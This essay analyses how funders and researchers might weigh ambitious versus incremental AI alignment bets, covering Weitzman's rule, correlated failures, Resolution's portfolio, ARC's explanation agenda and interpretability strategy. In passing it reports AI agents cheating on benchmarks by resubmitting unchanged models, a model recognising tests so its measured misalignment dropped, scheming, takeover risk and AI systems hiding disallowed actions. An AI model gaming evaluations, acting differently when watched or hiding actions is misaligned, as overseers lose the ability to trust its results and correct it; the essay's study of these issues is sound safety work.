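Weitzman's rule assumes you have enough time for a second attempt. Suppose advanced AI might arrive after you finish the first project but before you could finish another. If s is the chance that you still have time for a second project, starting with the long shot is worth 8 + 11.7s and starting with the incremental project is worth 13 + 6.5s. The long shot should come first only if s is above 96%, so even a 4% risk of running out of time reverses the order. If s is 50%, starting with the long shot is worth 13.85 and starting with the incremental project is worth 16.25. Weitzman noted that a binding time horizon favours less risky projects.

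A funder with enough money and good researchers can avoid the problem by paying for both projects at once. This costs 4 and yields 23.5 on average, for a net value of 19.5, only 0.2 less than trying them in the best order with unlimited time. An extra long shot matters only if all the other long shots fail, in which case it has a 10% chance of improving the result from 15 to 100. The nth long shot therefore adds 8.5 × 0.9^(n−1) on average, which is more than its cost of 2 for the first 14, so each of those is worth funding. A short deadline can push a single researcher towards incremental work while giving a funder a reason to back many long shots in parallel.

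How soon a failure becomes apparent also matters. Suppose a pilot study costing 0.5 would rule out most of the bad cases. The long shot would pass it 20% of the time and then have a 50% chance of success for a further 1.5. The overall chance of success is still 10%, but the expected cost falls from 2 to 0.8. That saving of 1.2 is six times the gain from choosing the right order. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023), a survey of later work on Weitzman's problem, reports that his rule still works for projects with several stages if you recalculate the reservation value after each one. With a short deadline, an early test is worth even more because it saves time as well as money. But an alignment theory can remain promising for years without either working or clearly failing.

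Finally, the example assumes that one result can replace the other. If their benefits add up, the two projects are worth 21 in either order. If you need both results to get any benefit, it's still better to start with the long shot, but now because it will probably fail, which lets you skip the incremental project. This saves 1.8 units on average, nine times as much as when the results are substitutes.

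A deadline could affect this in either direction. If advanced AI arrives soon, it will probably resemble today's systems, so incremental methods designed for those systems are more likely to be adequate substitutes for an ambitious solution. But developers also need safeguards for the systems they already use. Weitzman points out that starting with a cheap, low-risk project can be best if it provides benefits during the search, even if something better will eventually replace it.

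### Attempts that fail together

Ten projects that each have a 10% chance of success have a 65% chance of at least one success if their outcomes are independent. If the projects all succeed or fail together, running ten gives the same 10% chance as running one.

Most real portfolios are somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will arrive before any of the ten projects can finish, and that each has a 20% chance of success if it doesn't. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is 45%, and adding more projects cannot raise it above 50%. A short deadline can therefore make otherwise unrelated long shots fail together.

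Christiano thinks current approaches to alignment are highly correlated. Researchers are trying many ways of shaping what models learn, but very capable models might learn to game their training however developers set it up. Methods for monitoring and controlling AI could also all stop working at about the same point, when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. This supports the case for his own group, ARC, which is pursuing a different approach. He estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals.

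Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They judge that RLHF shares five of these weaknesses with two related methods, one that uses feedback from an AI system instead of humans and one that uses a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. For example, all three could fail if models deceive their developers from early in training. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalise from their training in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai call these theoretical judgments exploratory, and sharing a weakness doesn't mean that two techniques will always fail together.

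They recommend prioritizing techniques that fail in different circumstances from the leading ones, even if those techniques are less reliable. Suppose there is a 25% chance that all existing approaches fail together. A new project with a 70% chance of success doesn't help if it always fails when the existing approaches do. An independent project with a 10% chance of success lowers the chance of having no working method from 25% to 22.5%. This is one of the better arguments for long shots in alignment, and it doesn't depend on heavy tails. But an unusual approach can still rely on the same assumptions as the others, so someone proposing a long shot on these grounds should explain why it could work when the leading methods don't.

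One advantage of correlation is that trying one project tells you something about the others. If ten projects are certain to succeed or fail together, you can try one and abandon the rest if it fails. It therefore makes more sense to try correlated projects one at a time and run independent ones in parallel. But no simple rule like Weitzman's works for correlated projects in general, and Beyhaghi and Cai report that even approximating the best search well can be computationally infeasible.

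### Resolution's portfolio

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, an organisation built around this idea. Irving and other researchers from the UK AI Security Institute founded it in 2026, originally as Sequent, with researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies learning theory to alignment. The founders describe its work as a portfolio of theoretical and empirical bets, "all of which could fail". They hope that success in any of them would give people more confidence, before training an AI system, that it will be aligned. Possible research areas include ways of supervising systems more capable than people, the theory of how neural networks learn, and game theory.

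The founders believe safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few bets, most of them purely empirical. If they are right, Resolution makes the field's portfolio more diverse. It is less clear how independent its own bets are of one another. They share a chief scientist, a funder and the same tools for automating research, and several depend on whether theory developed under simplified assumptions remains useful for real neural networks. Resolution plans to give its research directors substantial autonomy, partly to preserve diversity.

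It argues for putting the bets in one organisation because partial successes can fill each other's gaps. For example, learning theory might identify when developers should intervene in training, and work on supervision might show them what to change. This would make success more likely in both areas but also make the bets more dependent on each other. The founders point out that if separate groups share ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, there will be very few exchanges (about six in three years).

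Of the $160 million, Resolution will receive $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing power. This gives the funder some of the benefit of funding in stages, although neither condition tests whether the research is succeeding. The base also includes a small budget for grants to other groups, which could add bets less tied to Resolution's own. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to the confirmed grant. That speed is valuable if time is short, but it leaves little time to judge each bet separately.

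### Whether judging can keep up

AI systems can now make some kinds of alignment research much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of AI agents to look for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for human researchers. They produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them.

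The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on larger models. On all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The AI score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy ones, so the optimizer's curse makes it look better than it is.

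The agents also tried fewer different ideas than the number of attempts suggests. About sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of the methods for power seeking used a single family of techniques. When Chen and colleagues made agents working on these two problems propose more novel methods, the winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate audit of the models' behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The agents cheated in 39 attempts, and in 26 of those they resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, so they tested nothing new.

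These problems were suitable for automation because benchmarks already existed, so judging an attempt also took little effort. Long shots often lack such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that alignment involves many tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, including deciding which research directions to pursue. Training AI systems to win human approval could leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice, and a large volume of results could pressure reviewers to check each one less carefully.

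AI-generated results may also share mistakes, because the agents producing them have the same model and training data. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers, each offering evidence that a new system is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, anyone who treats them as independent will be far too confident that the system is safe.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly the cost of judging alignment research is falling, but that cost limits how many attempts a budget can cover. Suppose a project costs $150 to carry out and $150 to judge. If AI cuts the cost of carrying it out to $4 but judging still costs $150, the same budget pays for about twice as many attempts. If the value of results follows a Pareto distribution with an alpha of 2, the best result would be about 1.4 times as good. If the cost of judging also fell to $4, the budget would pay for about 38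 times as many attempts, and the best result would be about six times as good.

Careless judging would make the extra attempts even less useful. In the earlier example, suppose you try the long shot first and stop if it seems to succeed. If more than 57% of failures look like successes, you would do better to try only the incremental project, even ignoring any harm from relying on a method that doesn't work. AI forecasts of research results might help to filter attempts, but they have been tested mainly on familiar kinds of work with quick results.

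Resolution hopes that combining theory with experiments will provide better filters. But it acknowledges that choosing the right definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that its proofs will be about simplified models. Irving co-wrote the warning about automated alignment, and Resolution isn't confident that automation will work in time. For now, cheaper AI research mainly strengthens the case for long shots whose results someone can check cheaply and reliably. For other long shots, a funder may gain more by paying for better reviewers than for more attempts.

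## Applying the checks to two alignment bets

Both bets below are attempts to explain how neural networks work. ARC wants an algorithm that finds explanations automatically, even if no person could read them, while interpretability researchers have mostly looked for explanations that people can follow. ARC's director has published estimates of its odds and payoff, but nobody has done the same for interpretability, so the calculation has to start from different information in each case.

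### ARC's plan

We can measure how often a language model solves a certain kind of maths problem by testing it on thousands of them, but we can't predict the result by analysing the network. In physics and number theory, predictions like this usually become possible in the end. If simulated billiard balls keep drifting to one side of the table, someone eventually explains the drift by deducing it from the rules of the simulation. ARC wants to automate this kind of deduction, which it calls mechanistic explanation, for any trained network.

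A researcher at ARC describes the hoped-for process in three steps. ARC would monitor training to detect structure as the network acquires it. ARC would then use that structure to improve an estimator, a program that predicts the network's behaviour by deduction instead of by trying examples. The estimator would take a description of the situations the network might face and predict how safely the network would behave in them.

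Developers could build these predictions into training. At present, two models that behave identically during training get identical scores, even if one is honest only because it believes it is being trained. With an estimator that predicted how each would behave elsewhere, developers could penalise the dishonest one. They could also use it to estimate how likely an incident would be to look terrible if people investigated it. That probability should rise sharply when a takeover attempt begins, even though the estimator would never identify the attempt as such. Christiano accepts that this would miss a takeover that also fooled the investigators, and that dealing with such cases needs further philosophical work.

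He thinks the plan rests mainly on two hypotheses. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity. Mathematicians have been able to explain by hand the surprising patterns they discover by hand, so if automatic search can find a network, perhaps it can also find the network's explanation. He gives the second hypothesis less than even odds. If we put the hypotheses at 95% and 40%, the chance that both are true is 38%. For ARC to have a 10% chance overall, everything else the plan needs, including finishing in time, must then have about a one in four chance.

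So far, ARC has developed estimation methods that can compete with sampling, which means running a computation on random inputs and averaging the results. It has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for networks with random weights. These networks haven't learned anything, so predicting them is only a first step. When Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026, it couldn't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks in its test collection, AlgZoo. One network it couldn't fully explain has 432 parameters, whereas the largest language models have trillions.

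A critic in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* doubts that the method would reliably explain scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned to pursue other goals later. Scheming may not affect how well the model performs in training, so an explanation that covers only what matters for performance could leave it out, and one that covers everything would be far too large. Christiano replied that ARC had much clearer and bolder answers in 2026 than a year earlier, though he wasn't sure the critic would find them more comforting.

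### What Christiano's estimates imply

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%, a fall of 0.4 percentage points. If the whole reduction came from achieving those goals, success would have to lower the risk by 4 percentage points (0.4/0.1).

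Whether 4 points is plausible depends on how often the world would need ARC's approach. Suppose existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, the middle of Christiano's range, and half of those breakdowns would end in a takeover. Breakdowns would then account for 12.5 points of takeover risk, and ARC's success would have to prevent about a third of those takeovers to reduce the risk by 4 points. If people usually find another solution and only a fifth of breakdowns end in a takeover, breakdowns would account for 5 points, and ARC's success would have to prevent 80% of those takeovers.

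Success might also need to be worth more or less than 4 points. Christiano's 0.4 includes some smaller ways ARC could help. If these account for a quarter of it, success needs to be worth only 3 points. But someone might reach ARC's goals later even if ARC stopped now. If there is a 4% chance of that happening in time, ARC's current work adds only 6 percentage points to the chance of success, and success must then be worth 6.7 points.

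In the table, the payoff stays at 4 points while the other inputs change. The last two columns show how much an incremental project with the same cost would have to reduce the risk to match ARC.

| Chance of success | Gain that others would supply anyway | ARC's expected reduction | Needed from a project certain to succeed | Needed from a project with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0.40 points | 0.40 points | 0.50 points |
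| 10% | Half | 0.20 points | 0.20 points | 0.25 points |
| 2% | None | 0.08 points | 0.08 points | 0.10 points |
| 2% | Half | 0.04 points | 0.04 points | 0.05 points |

Of ARC's own inputs, the chance of success matters most. Lowering it from 10% to 2% cuts the value fivefold, while assuming that others would have achieved half the gain anyway only halves it. Christiano already intends his figure to be the difference ARC makes, so only someone who thinks he has underestimated other people's progress should halve it. A larger payoff can make up for a low chance of success only up to a point. With a 2% chance, ARC would be worth 0.4 points only if success eliminated the entire 20-point risk.

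Nobody knows what an incremental project of the same cost would achieve. If it would certainly reduce the risk by 0.1 points, ARC is better in the first two rows and worse in the last two. ARC's break-even chance of success is then 2.5%, or 5% if others would supply half the gain. If the incremental project would reduce the risk by only 0.01 points, ARC is better in every row, and if it would reduce the risk by 0.5 points, ARC is worse in every row. The dispute between 2% and 10% changes the decision only when the incremental project's reduction is between 0.01 and 0.5 points.

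A reader who finds 2% and 10% equally believable should use their average, 6%, which gives 0.24 points. Christiano seems to have already allowed for the fact that ambitious theories usually fail, so that alone isn't a reason to discount his 10% heavily. But he published the estimate while explaining why he had chosen ARC over his other options and inviting people to join. People tend to end up working on projects they have overrated, so some discount is reasonable.

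The estimate also leaves out the harm a success could do. Someone who understood how a network achieves its results might be able to build a more capable one. If a quarter of successes raised the risk by 4 points and the rest lowered it by 4, the expected reduction would fall from 0.4 points to 0.2.

Finally, these are averages for all of ARC's work, but someone considering a job there needs to know how much one more researcher would add. If the plan takes 50 researcher-years, Christiano's estimate comes to 0.008 points per researcher-year, and the last row of the table to 0.0008. One more researcher might add much less than the average if progress depends on a few central ideas, or more if the work is short of people.

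### Whether to aim for a full explanation of neural networks

In *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues for trying to understand neural networks completely. He gives two main reasons. Understanding a model can settle questions that observing its behaviour can't, such as whether it is scheming. And if people know why a method works, it is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give warning before it fails. Gao accepts that full understanding might not be possible, but thinks the point of research is "to make big bets with big payoffs".

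Gao also argues that researchers can measure their progress. They can replace a network's internal activity with what their explanation predicts and check whether the network still performs well. They can also disable everything outside a circuit, the set of parts thought to produce a behaviour, and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones for now.

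There has been progress on the weaker tests. A well-known 2022 circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, it trains new models in which most connections are zero, instead of explaining existing ones. According to *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, these models are so expensive to train that developers will probably never build frontier models this way. The team hopes to fully interpret a moderate-sized model, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and learn general principles from it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the work as "a very ambitious bet".

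Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team had been disappointed by progress, including its own, towards complete explanations. It now prefers problems that matter for safety and can be tested on today's models, and it starts with the simplest method that might work. It spends about two weeks on open-ended exploration, then looks for a task that would show whether an insight is real.

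The team learned this partly from sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler features. It spent much of 2024 improving them, and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed the original activity. But nobody could say what a smaller, non-zero error meant for safety. The team learned much more from testing specific predictions. For example, it expected a classifier built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The autoencoders were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

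Nanda began his talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with a case from Anthropic in which a partial understanding of a model was enough to repair an important safety test. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to recognising a test and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of investment.

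One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it's nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, giving Newton and Darwin as examples. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from marginal improvements. The objection is a fair reason to leave room for curiosity, but it doesn't help anyone choose a long shot, because it implies that nobody can tell which curious researcher is about to make a breakthrough.

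A more practical objection is that it isn't clear what complete understanding would mean. A commenter on *An ambitious vision for interpretability* argues that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. If the goal is only to give more reliable answers than simple methods do, it is hard to distinguish from pragmatic interpretability. Coefficient Giving has a rule against funding projects when nobody is sure what success would look like, so Gao's measurable milestones would be easier for it to fund than the final goal.

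Anthropic's team had also aimed for a full account of how models work. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading it may catch fewer problems. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, and the company needs to find out why.

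Anthropic already had a practical result to build on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so auditors still have to check the descriptions. Lindsey thinks it is becoming more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

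### New evidence for the ambitious side

While these teams were changing direction, other researchers found that networks may be easier to understand than most people had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata disputes the usual view that individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers must untangle them before studying anything else. Preliminary audits of an open model, Qwen3-32B, suggest that about 90% of neuron responses have one main job and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

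In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a related model more formally. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description recovered 73% of the recoverable performance.

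Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came from work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread across many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts, so researchers could still interpret them.

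These results make a full explanation more likely, but they are weaker evidence for the large payoff than for useful tools. A complete explanation is valuable mainly because it could rule out hidden behaviour, and that behaviour might depend on the few per cent of neurons that nobody understands, or on weak activations. Small errors could also build up. If an explanation passed through ten neurons in a row and each description kept 73% of the effect, only 4% would be left. This model is pessimistic because a network's parts can compensate for one another, but it shows why describing neurons well isn't the same as explaining a network. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished designs, though some of the work probably transfers.

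### How time changes the choice

Gao gives no probability of success, so we have to calculate the break-even probability instead. Suppose a pragmatic project would reduce the risk by 0.1 points and a full explanation by 4 points, the same as for ARC. At equal cost, the full explanation needs at least a 2.5% chance of arriving in time to matter. The table splits this into the chance that there is enough time and the chance of success if there is.

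| Yearly chance that broadly superhuman AI arrives | Years needed | Chance of enough time | Chance of success needed, given enough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 60% | 4% |
| 5% | 3 | 86% | 3% |
| 20% | 10 | 11% | 23% |
| 20% | 3 | 51% | 5% |

Ambitious interpretability needs only a small chance of success if AI progress is slow, but nearly a one in four chance if progress is fast and the work takes ten years. A chance that high would be hard to defend for a goal that might be impossible. How long the work takes is therefore the most important input for anyone who expects advanced AI soon. AI agents might shorten it considerably, since they already write and test descriptions of neurons. Google DeepMind's team says it particularly values work that pays off within two to five years, because it considers AGI likely enough to arrive that soon.

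Partial success strengthens the case for the ambitious bet. If an attempt that fell short still produced half the value of a pragmatic project, a 1.3% chance of a full explanation in time would be enough, and the figures in the last column would roughly halve. Partial success is realistic, because sparse autoencoders failed at their original purpose but still helped researchers find hidden goals in models. Anthropic's researchers can also study unreleased models and investigate incidents that outsiders can't, so they give up more by spending a year on long-term theory than a group working on open models would. Anthropic's decision to change direction and Gao's decision to continue can therefore both be right.

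Google DeepMind makes a similarly limited claim. It calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and argues only that the next researcher to enter the field would probably do more good on practical tasks. This also answers part of Shlegeris's complaint about what interpretability researchers could have done instead. That complaint was stronger when most of them were pursuing the same goal, because those who remain become harder to replace as others leave.

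### The premises applied to both bets

Taking the premises in order, and then the other checks, gives the following record.

| Check | ARC | Full explanation through interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Research impact is very unequal | Known for citations and inventions | Known for citations and inventions |
| Alignment impact is similarly unequal | Unknown | Unknown |
| The long shot has better access to a large payoff | Guessed: it might work if the leading methods fail together | Guessed: understanding might carry over to future models |
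| Someone can judge its odds in advance | Unknown: Christiano's 10% has no comparable record behind it | Unknown: experienced teams disagree and give no odds |
| Nobody else would do it in time | Guessed: few people work on it, but AI systems might take over | Guessed: several groups continue, with fewer people |
| It would do more good than harm | Guessed: understanding could also speed up AI | Guessed: the same concern applies |

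The only entries marked as known barely affect either decision. If a project has an estimated 10% chance of removing 4 points of risk, its expected value is 0.4 points whether other alignment projects have equal impact or differ a thousandfold. The distribution of impact across projects matters only for deciding how much to trust the estimate, because a 4-point payoff is more plausible in a field where a few projects achieve that much.

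The argument for ARC is stronger on the third premise, because it is about what happens when other methods fail. In response to the claim that AI could do the work later, Christiano argues that people would have very little attention for new ideas during a crisis like that. AI systems might by then be producing research that looks good but that nobody can check quickly, so some of the thinking has to happen beforehand. If he is right, ARC's work could matter even if AI systems eventually do most of the research.

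A funder that backs both bets spreads its risk less than it might expect, because both will fail if nobody can find an explanation for the behaviour of large networks. Some of the risk is separate, since ARC's plan doesn't require readable neurons and Gao's doesn't require an estimator that works without human understanding. But Christiano regards ambitious interpretability as quite similar to ARC's plan, and thinks ARC's version is significantly more likely to work.

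### When each team should stop

Christiano says that if ARC's plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. That is unusual for alignment theory, and it considerably reduces the time and effort at risk. Suppose ARC gives itself a year to explain the AlgZoo models, which he considers a huge milestone. Suppose also that it would succeed 90% of the time if the whole plan is going to work, and 20% of the time if it isn't.

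| Chance of success at the start | After reaching the milestone | After missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33%, worth 1.3 points | 1.4%, worth 0.05 points |
| 2% | 8%, worth 0.34 points | 0.3%, worth 0.01 points |

If the full plan takes three years and an incremental project would remove 0.1 points for the same money, the last two years' funding could buy about 0.07 points elsewhere. Someone who started at 10% should therefore stop if ARC misses the milestone, and someone who started at 2% should support the remaining work if ARC reaches it. A good test could settle a disagreement that the two couldn't settle by argument. It would also save money, because a funder that started at 10% and stopped after a miss would pay for only about a year and a half on average but keep 0.36 of the 0.4 points.

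The 90% and 20% are invented, and ARC should write down its own figures before it knows the result. If ARC thinks a failing plan would reach the milestone 60% of the time, reaching it would raise the chance of success only from 10% to 14%. Better estimates for random networks shouldn't count as reaching the milestone, because they don't address the harder problem of learned behaviour. Christiano has said that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training. If a model needs a thousand times as much computing to train but a million times as much to explain, the method will fall further behind as models grow.

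Gao's metrics are the natural tests for ambitious interpretability. A team could set a date by which some technique must score above zero on one of the strictest tests, and a later date for fully explaining a model the size of GPT-1. One commenter on his post thinks an agenda is promising if it could lead somewhere within ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. That may be a fair description of the research, but a team that works for ten years without intermediate tests may discover its mistake too late for the answer to matter.

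A team should also check that fuller explanations improve safety work. Google DeepMind describes an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked others to find it. An ambitious team could repeat this with many hidden goals and compare its methods with simpler ones given the same time and computing power. If after two years its explanations had become more complete but hadn't helped it find more of the goals, the team should move most of its researchers to other work.

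Pragmatic teams need a stopping rule too. Anthropic's work will have failed by its own standard if, by mid-2028, 18 months after the announcement, its tools haven't caught serious problems that reading a model's answers and written reasoning would have missed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is an encouraging start. A subtler warning would be having to rebuild the tools for each new generation of models, with less time to do it. That would be a reason to put some researchers back on the ambitious problem, because the team would be losing the practical benefits that had justified leaving it.
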